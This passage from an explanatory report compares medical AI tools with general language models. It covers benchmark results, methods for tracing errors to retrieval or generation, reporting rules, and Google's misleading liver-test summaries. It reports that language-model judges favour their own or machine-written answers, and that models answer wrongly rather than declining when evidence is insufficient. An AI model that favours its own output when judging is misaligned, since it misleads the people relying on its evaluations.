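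The main score is an F1, with mild, moderate and severe errors weighted 1, 8 and 24. In an invented case, four actions are needed, and omitting them would be a severe error for one, a moderate error for another and a mild error for the other two, for a total weight of 34. An answer omits the most important action, includes the other three and adds one mildly inappropriate suggestion. Its recall is 10/34, or 0.29, its precision is 10/11, or 0.91, and its F1 is 0.44. Including the missing action would raise the F1 to 0.99, even with the inappropriate suggestion. An answer that includes all the important actions therefore scores well, and minor excess hardly lowers its score.

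The researchers tested 20 notable models and four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. According to Palmer, it was 2.9% to 5.4% for the clinical tools and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

For comparison, recommending nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Each of these cases had at least one action that all three physicians considered it a severe error to omit. In the other 63%, a system could make a severe error only by recommending something harmful.

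These percentages assume that a doctor follows the answer exactly and adds nothing, so they are not rates of harm to patients. The automatic grader also often counted a step as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without advice.

The clinical tools' lead could come partly from their instructions. General models improved when a prompt asked for complete recommendations, while the clinical tools got worse. Wu and colleagues think this is because the tools already have carefully written instructions. But the tools as a group outperformed the four best general models with every prompt tested, so a request for completeness does not explain the whole gap. The tools also lost less accuracy when the researchers changed irrelevant details of a case.

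Any bias in the benchmark seems more likely to have favoured the general models. General models proposed the list of actions and graded the answers, and three of the lead researchers have consulted for Google DeepMind, which makes such models.

The gap is also recent. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that in the first version of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases and AMBOSS's tool made 11.9. Both the benchmark and the systems have changed since then, so it is unclear what caused the gap.

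The July results give little basis for choosing among the four tools, because the differences between them in severe errors were not statistically significant. Several companies nevertheless used the results in advertising. In *Independent benchmark* (2026), AMBOSS claims first place, with an F1 of 86.15% and severe errors in 2.9% of cases. Mullie (2026) promotes Doximity in an article titled *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*.

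The API tests did not include UpToDate Expert AI. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells the product, reports 99.9% "clinical alignment" across more than 15,000 criteria in an evaluation it designed itself. That figure can't be compared with the NOHARM scores.

### A later study that favours OpenEvidence

According to Palmer, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared. In the resulting preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked on OpenEvidence. The physicians judged answers to questions from their own specialty and did not know which systems had answered. OpenEvidence's competitors were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web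 search.

The researchers measured each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness.

Physicians tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its win difference for accuracy was +2.1, so brevity may explain much of its poor result. OpenEvidence scored +17.2 even when its answer was shorter, so length does not explain its lead.

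OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and the lead author analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The researchers have released the questions, answers and ratings.

The selection of participants is a more serious weakness. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these respondents already had an OpenEvidence account and may have recognised or preferred its style. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was +33.8 among physicians with accounts and +22.6 among those without, so familiarity may have increased the lead but doesn't account for all of it. Physicians without accounts who answer a survey from OpenEvidence may still differ from other doctors.

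The ratings for sources deserve less weight because the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. OpenEvidence's largest lead in that analysis, +38.8, was for source quality. Some answers mentioned a guideline by name, which gave the physicians some basis for a rating, but they could not judge whether the cited sources supported the text. Agreement about which answer was easier to check was barely better than chance (weighted kappa of 0.09).

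### Why the rankings differ

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questions | Queries to a hospital's GPT | Requests for specialist advice | Questions to OpenEvidence |
| Access to clinical tools | Browser | API | API |
| Main scoring method | Physicians rate each answer | Software checks a list of actions, weighted by harm | Physicians compare two answers |
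| Better performers | General models | Clinical tools | OpenEvidence |

Doctors probably choose a tool to suit the question. Adam Rodman, one of the senior NOHARM researchers, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Queries may therefore favor the type of tool they were sent to, whether that is a hospital's GPT or OpenEvidence. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries tended to be short, while those in the preprint were far longer. NOHARM is less prone to this bias because its cases were originally addressed to human specialists.

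OpenEvidence did worse than the general models on HealthBench in one study and better in the other, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the conflicting results. Feng and colleagues included 187 HealthBench questions, on which OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was +14.1. The two studies used different samples of HealthBench questions, different graders, different versions of the systems and different ways of accessing OpenEvidence.

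The choice of graders could explain the reversal. Vishwanath and colleagues used language models to score HealthBench, and Peter Bonis, the chief medical officer of UpToDate's owner, argued that such judges "tend to reward family resemblance". Feng and colleagues found some support for this when they had three general models judge the same pairs as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the combined ranking from all three judges had almost no correlation with the physicians' ranking (−0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1). But the judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, so self-preference alone may not explain the reversal.

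The scoring criteria also matter. NOHARM gives no credit for clarity, so a disorganised answer that includes every important action would do well on it but lose points with the NYU physicians. This fits OpenEvidence's low clarity rating, but it fits less well with the comments about missing safety information, since NOHARM should have penalised those omissions heavily. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and the NOHARM tests in May and June, or the browser version may have been worse.

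Prompting also affects the ranking. General models did better on NOHARM when prompted to give complete recommendations, and a clinical tool may already have hidden instructions to do this. The general models in the preprint had little clinical prompting, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may have limited their performance. A hospital that writes its own instructions for a general model could therefore get better results than these comparisons suggest.

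### Why these studies do not isolate retrieval

The general models in the *Nature Medicine* study could search the web, so the study did not compare systems with and without retrieval. Google AI Overview also draws on search, and it scored about the same as the clinical tools. At most, the study compares open-web search with search of more selective medical sources, and differences between the generators confound even that comparison.

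The makers of the clinical tools keep their underlying models secret, and without knowing how a tool's generator performs alone, nobody can tell from the final scores whether retrieval helped. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that a tool's generator is 6 points less accurate than a leading general model and retrieval adds 4 points. The tool would score 2 points lower than the general model even though retrieval had helped it. If its generator were as accurate as the general model and retrieval still added 4 points, the tool would score 4 points higher than the general model.

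Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that the tools' lower scores are hard to explain without knowing how the tools were designed. Oermann told Palmer that one possible reason is that RAG can fetch the wrong references. This is plausible, given what ClashEval and the distraction experiments found about misleading text, but his team did not examine which passages the tools retrieved.

NOHARM also cannot separate the effects of retrieval from those of generation, because it scores only the final answer and does not assess citations. The clinical tools may have made fewer omissions because their searches found checklists and guidelines, because their instructions asked for complete plans, or because their generators were better. When a tool omitted an important action, the search may have missed the evidence or the generator may have ignored it.

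None of the three studies tested a clinical tool with its retrieval switched off. The companies could do this fairly easily by running the same generator with the same instructions, once with retrieved passages and once without. They would also have to remove any instruction to answer only from the sources, as Bal and Puhan's test without passages showed.

### Evidence on patient outcomes

The NOHARM researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians, which comes closer to clinical practice. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans scored higher when the physicians had access to AI, but physicians who used it still scored below many AI systems alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, so a correct answer may not improve a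 physician's plan.

OpenEvidence (2026) drew a different lesson from the same study, stressing in a press release that physicians who were free to choose used its tool in 22.3% of their responses, compared with 19.8% for all other external AI chatbots combined. This shows that doctors like the product, but the study has no data on whether their patients do better, because the plans were for written cases and software graded them.

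Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Rodman doubts that anyone should expect that of products he regards as reference materials. But doctors also use AI for second opinions, where a wrong or incomplete answer could change a patient's treatment.

Oermann has suggested tracking the patients of doctors with and without access to language models. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, would compare readmissions, medical errors and deaths between health systems that happened to adopt different tools. Ethan Goh, another of the NOHARM researchers, thinks such a study is possible but warns that it would have to account for many other differences between the systems. Randomised trials would largely avoid that problem, but his colleague Jonathan Chen points out that the technology changes faster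 than researchers can finish them.

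## Methods for tracing an error to retrieval or generation

Kim and colleagues needed 18 annotators to follow the evidence from search to answer. A hospital that wants to explain one wrong answer needs far less human labor, because a language model can attempt the two judgments that make up most of the work. These are whether a passage supports a particular statement and whether the passages together are enough to answer the question. Published methods exist for automating each judgment, although the first two described below were developed outside medicine.

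### Comparing claims with passages

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) automated the first judgment in *RAGChecker*. A language model splits both the system's answer and a reference answer into single-fact claims, then tests whether each claim follows from a given text (entailment). The method needs a reference answer for every test question, but nobody has to label passages by hand.

Two of the resulting measures describe the retriever:

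Claim recall = reference claims that the retrieved passages entail / all reference claims

Context precision = retrieved passages that entail at least one reference claim / all retrieved passages

The main measures for the generator are:

Context utilization = reference claims that both the passages and the answer entail / reference claims that the passages entail

Noise sensitivity = answer claims that the passages entail but the reference does not / all answer claims

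Hallucination = answer claims that neither the passages nor the reference entails / all answer claims

Self-knowledge = answer claims that the reference entails but the passages do not / all answer claims

Suppose a reference answer has four claims and the retrieved passages entail three of them. The system's answer makes five claims: two of those three, the fourth reference claim from the model's memory, one found in a passage but not in the reference answer, and one found in neither. Claim recall is 3/4 and context utilization is 2/3. Self-knowledge (the claim from memory), noise sensitivity (the claim found only in a passage) and hallucination (the claim found in neither) are each 1/5. Ru and colleagues also split noise sensitivity by whether the passage containing the unwanted claim was relevant.

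One study tested eight systems on ten subjects, including 511 BioASQ questions. With BM25 as the retriever and GPT-4 as the generator, the retrieved passages for BioASQ contained 82.1% of the claims in the reference answers (claim recall), but GPT-4 included only 51.0% of those retrieved claims in its answers (context utilization). Overall, its answers contained 43.2% of the reference claims. Perfect retrieval would have raised that share to about 51% if GPT-4 had still used evidence at the same rate. Full use of the passages it already had would have raised it above 82%. Replacing BM25 with a stronger vector retriever changed the overall F1 score by −0.4 to +1.5 points on BioASQ, compared with 2.4 to 3.9 points on average across the ten subjects.

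These results suggest that the generator limits accuracy, but the test exaggerates its share of the errors. The researchers cut the corpus to about 198,000 documents, keeping BM25's best matches and the documents known to be relevant, which made retrieval easy. They also kept only questions with reference answers of more than 50 words, and a short, correct answer would omit many of the claims in such a reference.

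Noise sensitivity is also easy to misread. About 30% of GPT-4's claims on BioASQ were in the retrieved passages but not in the reference answer, and the method counts all of them as incorrect. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish claims that contradict the reference from claims that the reference omits. A true statement about a side effect could therefore count as noise, so a developer should read a sample of these claims before attributing them to generator error.

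To validate the method, ten annotators compared 280 pairs of answers. The correlation between the method's scores and the annotators' overall preferences was 0.62, compared with 0.70 between two annotators. The scores therefore roughly track the quality of answers, but nobody checked whether the diagnostic measures correctly identify the component that caused an error.

### Checking whether the evidence was sufficient

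In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) automated the second judgment, which needs no reference answer. They define passages as sufficient if they support a plausible, definite answer, and insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

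The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. In many pairs, the context was closely related to the question but inadequate to answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the labels. Checking whether the context contained the reference answer matched 81%.

That accuracy may not carry over to a hospital, even if the judge's error rates stay the same, because a smaller share of the hospital's questions may have sufficient evidence. Slightly over half of the test cases were sufficient. The published figures imply that the judge accepted about 94% of these and wrongly accepted about 7.5% of the insufficient ones. If only 200 of a hospital's 1,000 questions had sufficient evidence, the judge would accept 187 of those and 60 of the other 800. About a quarter of the accepted cases would then be insufficient, and a developer would blame the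 generator for some retrieval failures.

The table shows how four models did on the hand-labelled questions, in percent. The remaining answers in the sufficient group were refusals.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
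| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

When the evidence was insufficient, the models gave a wrong answer 15% to 40% of the time instead of declining. Passages can also make a model less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. These rates come from general-knowledge questions and 2024 models, so they may not apply to current clinical systems. Still, a wrong answer after a failed search is not purely the retriever's fault, because the generator could have declined.

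Evidence can also meet the definition of sufficient and still be false, because the judge has no reference to compare it with. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer replaces the correct one, and counts only a refusal as correct. As its title indicates, instructions to abstain did not solve the problem. A sufficiency check would probably accept the same passages, so someone still has to check the source.

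### How far automatic judges agree with clinicians

Recent medical validations of LLM judges show good agreement on some tasks and poor agreement on others. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, the judge sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (κ = 0.85).

*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with a senior ophthalmologist and a resident on 640 ratings. The judge agreed with the ophthalmologist more closely than the resident did on accuracy (κ = 0.79 against 0.66), but less closely on completeness (0.44 against 0.57). Completeness is harder to judge because the judge has to notice what is missing, and developers need to know this when a system leaves out a retrieved fact.

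Judging whether a passage is relevant may be harder still. GPT-4o did not agree with the labels from Kim and colleagues' experts much better than a judge that accepted every passage would. However, the experts had a list of required facts, while GPT-4o had to decide whether a passage contained evidence for the question. A judge that checks passages against explicit claims, as in RAGChecker, might do better.

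The choice of model can matter even more than the task. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models as judges on German hospital documents. The judges caught 13% to 90% of the clinical errors in patient letters, depending on the model and prompt. The judge that caught 90% also had the lowest overall agreement with the experts on that task, probably because it raised many false alarms. These texts were summaries and letters, not RAG answers, but a hospital choosing a judge faces the same trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms.

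A model that checks claims can be accurate overall and still miss many contradictions. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts on biomedical claims. Together, the small models matched 87.4% of the verdicts, but their F1 score for contradictions was only 41%. Overall accuracy could still be high because most claims were neither supported nor contradicted.

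The reference answer may also be wrong. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a physician reviewed 240 items that software had scored by looking for keywords. The physician agreed with the software on only 54.2% of them, and most of the disagreements came from defects in the reference answers. If a model lists the facts an answer must contain, that list also needs checking. Kim and colleagues had a medical student label 293 statements as essential or optional, and GPT-4o agreed with the student on 80.9% of them (κ = 0.55).

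Before relying on a judge, a hospital should therefore have a clinician label a sample of its own cases that includes enough errors and contradictions to measure how often the judge misses them.

### One wrong answer, step by step

People can check a single serious error by hand. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two reviewers split 96 answers about cancer patients. When the citations did not support an answer, they looked for a relevant document that the system had retrieved but not cited. They then attributed the problem to reasoning, to retrieval, or to information missing from the patient's record.

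In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks a hospital's RAG system for the dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a patient with a clot in the leg and severely impaired kidneys. The hospital's guideline recommends 1 mg/kg once a day for such patients. The system returns 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, which is the dose for patients with normal kidneys and twice the recommended daily amount for this patient.

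1. **Was the fact in the corpus?** A pharmacist searches the indexed passages and finds the kidney rule complete in one of them. It is important to search the passages and not the original guideline, because the software may have separated a dose from the heading that says whom it is for.
2. **Was it retrieved?** A developer repeats the original search but asks for 200 passages instead of the usual ten. The kidney rule is at rank 14.
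3. **Was it ranked high enough to reach the model?** No, because the system passes on only the top ten.
4. **Was it cited?** It could not be. The answer cites a passage on standard dosing, which ranked second.
5. **Was it stated correctly?** The answer repeats the standard dose accurately, but the cited passage does not cover impaired kidneys. A check that compared only the dose with its citation would have found no error.
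6. **Does the model get it right with no passages?** In ten runs without passages, it gives the once-daily dose only once.

The developer then gives the model only the kidney passage, and the model answers correctly in all ten runs. The ranking is therefore the main cause, and the first repairs to try are adding a re-ranker or retrieving more passages. Repeated runs are necessary because a model's answers can vary between runs.

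This last test should use the passage rather than the whole guideline. In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 54% of guideline questions correctly with the full document and 71% with three retrieved passages. A wrong answer with the full document could therefore just mean that the model failed to find the fact in a long text.

The table shows what other combinations of results would suggest when the system's original answer was wrong and the corpus contained the fact.

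| Did the fact reach the model? | Answer with no passages | Answer with only the right passage | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Wrong | Right | Retriever |
| No | Right | Right | Ambiguous |
| No | Either | Wrong | Both, since better search alone would not help |
| Yes | Either | Right | Generator, which did not pick out the evidence |
| Yes | Either | Wrong | Generator, unless the passage or reference answer is faulty |

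The second row would apply if the model had been able to state the kidney rule unaided but left it out when given the passage on standard dosing. A retriever that supplied the rule would have prevented the error, and so would a generator that detected that the standard dose did not apply. More runs can't settle which was at fault, so the developer has to choose which to repair based on cost and on which repair would fix more of the system's other errors.

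If the fact is not in the corpus, neither component could have found it, and the hospital has to add the missing document. The generator may still need fixing if it answered when it should have declined.

### Errors that the checks miss or cannot separate

An analysis that starts from wrong answers misses cases where the search failed but the model answered correctly from memory. Sivakumar and colleagues looked for these cases among 59 questions on US preventive-care guidelines. The search found the answer for 34 questions, but the system answered about 42 correctly. So for at least eight correct answers, their software did not recognise any retrieved passage as containing the answer.

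They report a much higher figure, classing 20 of the 59 answers (33.9%) as "lucky guesses". But they used this label whenever the search had failed and another model rated the answer as closely following the passages, whether or not the answer was correct. They classed another 29 answers as effective use of evidence. The two groups contain 49 answers, so at least seven must have been wrong. The software may also have missed some passages that gave the answer in different words. Still, even eight hidden failures out of 59 are a good reason to run the first three checks on a sample of correct answers too.

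A correct answer after a failed search does not always come from the model's memory alone. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient evidence. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess, and in others the passages supplied one fact and the model supplied the rest from memory.

Automatic judges can also make the same mistakes as the generator. In an example from Ji and colleagues, their text checker gave a 93% probability that the retrieved evidence supported the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The probability was high because the evidence did not mention Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous condition linked to aspirin in children. A generator given the same passages could make the same mistake. A separate database of drugs and diseases provided little support for the claim, and combining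 the database result with the text checker's result lowered the probability to 18%.

It is unclear how often the database helps. For the claims where the combined verdict differed from the text checker's, Ji and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with the combined verdict on 69.8% and with the text checker on 63.4%. These figures can't both be right, because an annotator can agree with only one of two differing yes-or-no verdicts, so the percentages can't add up to more than 100%.

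The risk of shared errors is greater when the same model writes and judges. Ru and colleagues used Llama 3 70B both as the checker and as one of the generators they tested. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a physician who did not know the source of each diagnosis found no sign that the judge favoured AI over humans, but only 37 patients had diagnoses from both. Pakull and colleagues found a clear bias in a different task. When they swapped the order of two discharge summaries, all six judges changed their vote towards the machine-written one more often than towards the human-written one. Using a judge from a different developer may reduce the problem, but models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

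Errors are harder to assign to the retriever or the generator when the system is an agent, because the generator writes the search queries. If a relevant document is not retrieved, the search may have ranked it badly or the generator may have written a poor query, as when a draft diagnosis of parvovirus led Kim and colleagues' search away from ehrlichiosis. The myeloma study counted it as a retrieval failure when a document existed but was not retrieved. Its system was an agent, however, so poor queries may have caused some of those failures.

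A clinician can partly separate errors in the agent's query from errors in the retriever by writing a sensible query and running it through the same search. If the relevant document appears, the agent's query was probably at fault; otherwise, the retriever probably was. This works less well when an agent searches several times, because a poor result in one search can lead to a poor query in the next. To see what the agent would have done after a corrected step, the developer has to rerun every step that followed.

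## How retrieval failures are reported

In the enoxaparin example, the developer could find the cause because the hospital could search its own index and rerun its own model. Anyone outside the hospital would see only a wrong dose with a real citation. Whether outsiders learn that the right passage was at rank 14 depends on who must report the error and what the report must contain.

### Research papers

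Medical researchers use reporting checklists so that others can judge and repeat their studies. Under *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*, a guideline for medical studies of language models, authors identify their study as developing, fine-tuning or evaluating a model. Adding a retriever to an existing model is neither development nor fine-tuning, so most RAG studies have to count as evaluations. Authors also report the model's version, the prompts, the settings and any comparison with other models or people. CHART, a 2025 guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice, covers which chatbot the researchers used, what they asked it and when. Authors can supply these details without stating which documents the system searched or how many passages the model received.

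REFINE, a 44-item checklist for medical studies of language models and similar systems, groups RAG with prompting and tool use as "inference-time adaptation", which means changing how a model behaves without changing its weights. This grouping makes clear that retrieval is part of the method, but readers learn very little from a paper that reports only "we used RAG".

A paper that names MedCPT as its retriever should also state whether it used the re-ranker, because MedCPT outscored BM25 on average only with it. Readers also need to know the corpus date, the number of passages, and the prompt's instructions for cases where the evidence was insufficient.

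The no-retrieval baseline is the most useful item to report, but it is easy to leave out or get wrong. The MedHopper study left it out, and Bal and Puhan included one but used a prompt that made the comparison unfair.

It is hard to tell how common such gaps are. Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 medical RAG studies for the revised version of their paper, but they did so to identify the most common components and did not count how many papers failed to report them. To count the omissions, a reviewer would need to check whether each paper reports the corpus and its date, the retriever, the number of passages and the baseline.

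### Clinical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains the four legal conditions under which software for clinicians is exempt:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
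- It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations and does not replace the clinician's judgement.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that developers identify their sources (for example, a guideline with its date or version), explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, and alert the clinician to missing patient data. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its basis. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA has not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

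RAG seems well suited to this condition because it can show the source next to the answer, but a citation doesn't show relevant evidence that the system left out. The doctor in the enoxaparin case could open the cited passage, confirm the standard dose and still not learn of the separate rule for patients with impaired kidneys.

In Kim and colleagues' revised figures, the 16 retrieved passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements, but the passages that GPT-4o cited supported only 30.6%, and those that Llama-3.1-8B cited supported 22.1%. A clinician who opened every cited passage would find evidence for less than a third of the must-have statements. They could not tell from the citations alone whether the search had failed to find evidence for the rest or the model had not cited it.

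The exemption also affects who has to report harm. A device manufacturer must tell FDA within 30 days of learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. The manufacturer must also investigate the cause. Hospitals have 10 working days to notify the manufacturer of a death or serious injury, and must also report deaths to FDA within that time. If a RAG tool is a device and its manufacturer has kept the retrieved passages, the investigation could identify a retrieval failure.

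A tool that meets the four conditions is not a device, so these duties do not apply to it. Its safety depends more on clinicians noticing errors, and they are least able to notice a missing passage. Software that gives recommendations to patients remains a device, but FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules for some products.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. AI in a medical device usually counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it goes on sale. The reporting duty does not yet apply to such devices. The Act's high-risk rules were due to cover them from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028.

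Even when the Act's reporting duty begins, it will add little in a case like the wrong enoxaparin dose. For medical devices, the Act limits this duty to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the EU's Medical Device Regulation already covers deaths and injuries. That regulation already applies, and it requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, including those to which a device contributed indirectly, and to send the authority their findings after investigating. The authority could therefore learn that a search had failed, but only if the tool is a medical device and its manufacturer can reconstruct the search.

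### A guideline assistant in the UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has tested a RAG system in its AI Airlock, where developers try out medical AI under the regulator's supervision to find out where the current rules fall short. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and included SmartGuideline, a tool from AutoMedica that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines and selected entries from the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock pilot cohort*, the tool gives no answer if it does not have enough information.

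The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* (October 2025), which the agency does not treat as formal guidance, compares AutoMedica's SmartGuideline with ChatGPT-4o. Doctors asked one of the two systems questions based on the guidelines and the drug reference, without being told which system they were using. AutoMedica tested an early version of SmartGuideline and then an improved one.

| Version tested | System | Answers with a hallucination | Omissions |
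|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 0 of 413 | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
| Early | ChatGPT-4o | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Improved | SmartGuideline | 0 of 436 | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| Improved | ChatGPT-4o | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

SmartGuideline's zero errors in 436 answers is a good result, but it is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.8%. The comparison also favoured SmartGuideline because its corpus contained the guidelines behind the questions. AutoMedica sorted ChatGPT-4o's 23 hallucinations by type, with some falling into more than one category. Twelve involved broadly correct information that did not match the underlying source, eight involved incorrect guideline sources, and only seven involved factual errors. Counting only factual errors, the difference is seven to zero, which is still unlikely to be due to chance but is much smaller than 23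 to zero.

The trial does not show how much of the improvement came from retrieval. SmartGuideline and ChatGPT-4o differ in more than their access to guidelines, and AutoMedica did not report results for SmartGuideline's language model without retrieval.

An omission here meant that the system gave no answer or responded that it lacked information that was available. SmartGuideline answered a question about "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". The corpus evidently contained the information, so the search may have missed it under the second wording, or the generator may have received it and declined to answer. MHRA says strict safety rules made the early version sensitive to wording, which fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

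The fall in omissions from 8.5% to 1.1% is just as hard to attribute. The early version had limited ability to rephrase questions and could search only the national guidelines, although many of the doctors' questions were about drugs. Either limitation could have caused omissions.

MHRA treats omissions as carrying no clinical risk because the tool gave the doctor nothing to act on. That is reasonable if the doctor then looks up the guideline, but less so if the doctor takes the lack of an answer to mean that no referral criteria exist. The definition also leaves out the omissions that Kim and colleagues measured, where an answer looks complete but lacks an essential fact. Such an answer could count as neither a hallucination nor an omission in this trial.

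AutoMedica also put 1,000 questions to the tool ten times each, and the repeated answers scored 97% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The tool was therefore fairly consistent overall, but two answers can be almost identical and still give different doses. The scores also do not show whether the search returned the same passages each time.

OncoFlow, another product in the pilot, came closer to reporting retrieval separately. It matches breast cancer patients to treatment guidelines, and its best configuration retrieved the relevant European and UK guidelines with 92% accuracy. MHRA reports that results depended strongly on the encoder and on how the developers split the documents. However, the accompanying chart compares language models, so the 92% may reflect both the search and the generator.

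### Google's liver-test summaries

In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, were giving people misleading health information. One example was the answer to "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". According to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, which carried the *Guardian*'s report, the summary gave many numbers with little context and did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. It also included no warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. A patient relying on these numbers could wrongly conclude that they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

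Published accounts do not settle whether the source or the summary was at fault. Okpanachi, in *Search At Your Own Risk As Google’s AI Hallucinates Liver Test*, traces the numbers to a website of Max Healthcare, a hospital group in India, and suggests that the summary took them out of context, but the article appeared on a consumer technology site and is weak evidence. If the web page explained whom the ranges applied to and the summary left that out, the generator was at fault. If the page gave only the numbers, the summary may have been faithful, and a better search would have found a page with the necessary warnings.

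Edwards (2026) argues in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* that AI Overviews can fail at both retrieval and generation. Google designed the feature assuming that highly ranked pages are accurate, but its ranking has long had problems with spam and pages written to rank well. The model can also draw wrong conclusions from accurate pages. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation that the company makes improvements when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". Misinterpreting a page is a generator error, but missing context could be a failure of either the retriever or the generator.

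Google also responded that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that many were not inaccurate and were supported by high-quality websites. This is compatible with the criticism, because a range can be correct for one laboratory or group of patients and still mislead someone else. Checking the summary against its source would not detect this problem.

After the *Guardian*'s investigation, Google removed the summaries for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests", but did not comment on the individual removals. Searches such as "lft reference range" still produced summaries. Removing a summary for one wording protects people who use that wording but does not fix the retriever or the generator. Google also left up a summary that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, although Edwards reports that standard medical guidance stresses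 maintaining weight.

Later that month, the British Liver Trust (2026) announced that Google had adjusted its summaries about liver blood tests, but warned that searches worded differently could still produce misleading summaries. The charity had noticed the problem in early 2025, and 70 health organisations had contributed to a report on Google's AI results that May, but it took about a year and international press coverage to get this one set of answers changed.

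In November 2026 the charity, now called Liver UK, joined an open letter that asked the UK government for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effects on patients (Liver UK, 2026). Monitoring could reveal such problems sooner, but it would identify their causes only if Google also disclosed which pages its system had used.

### Errors sorted by cause in legal research

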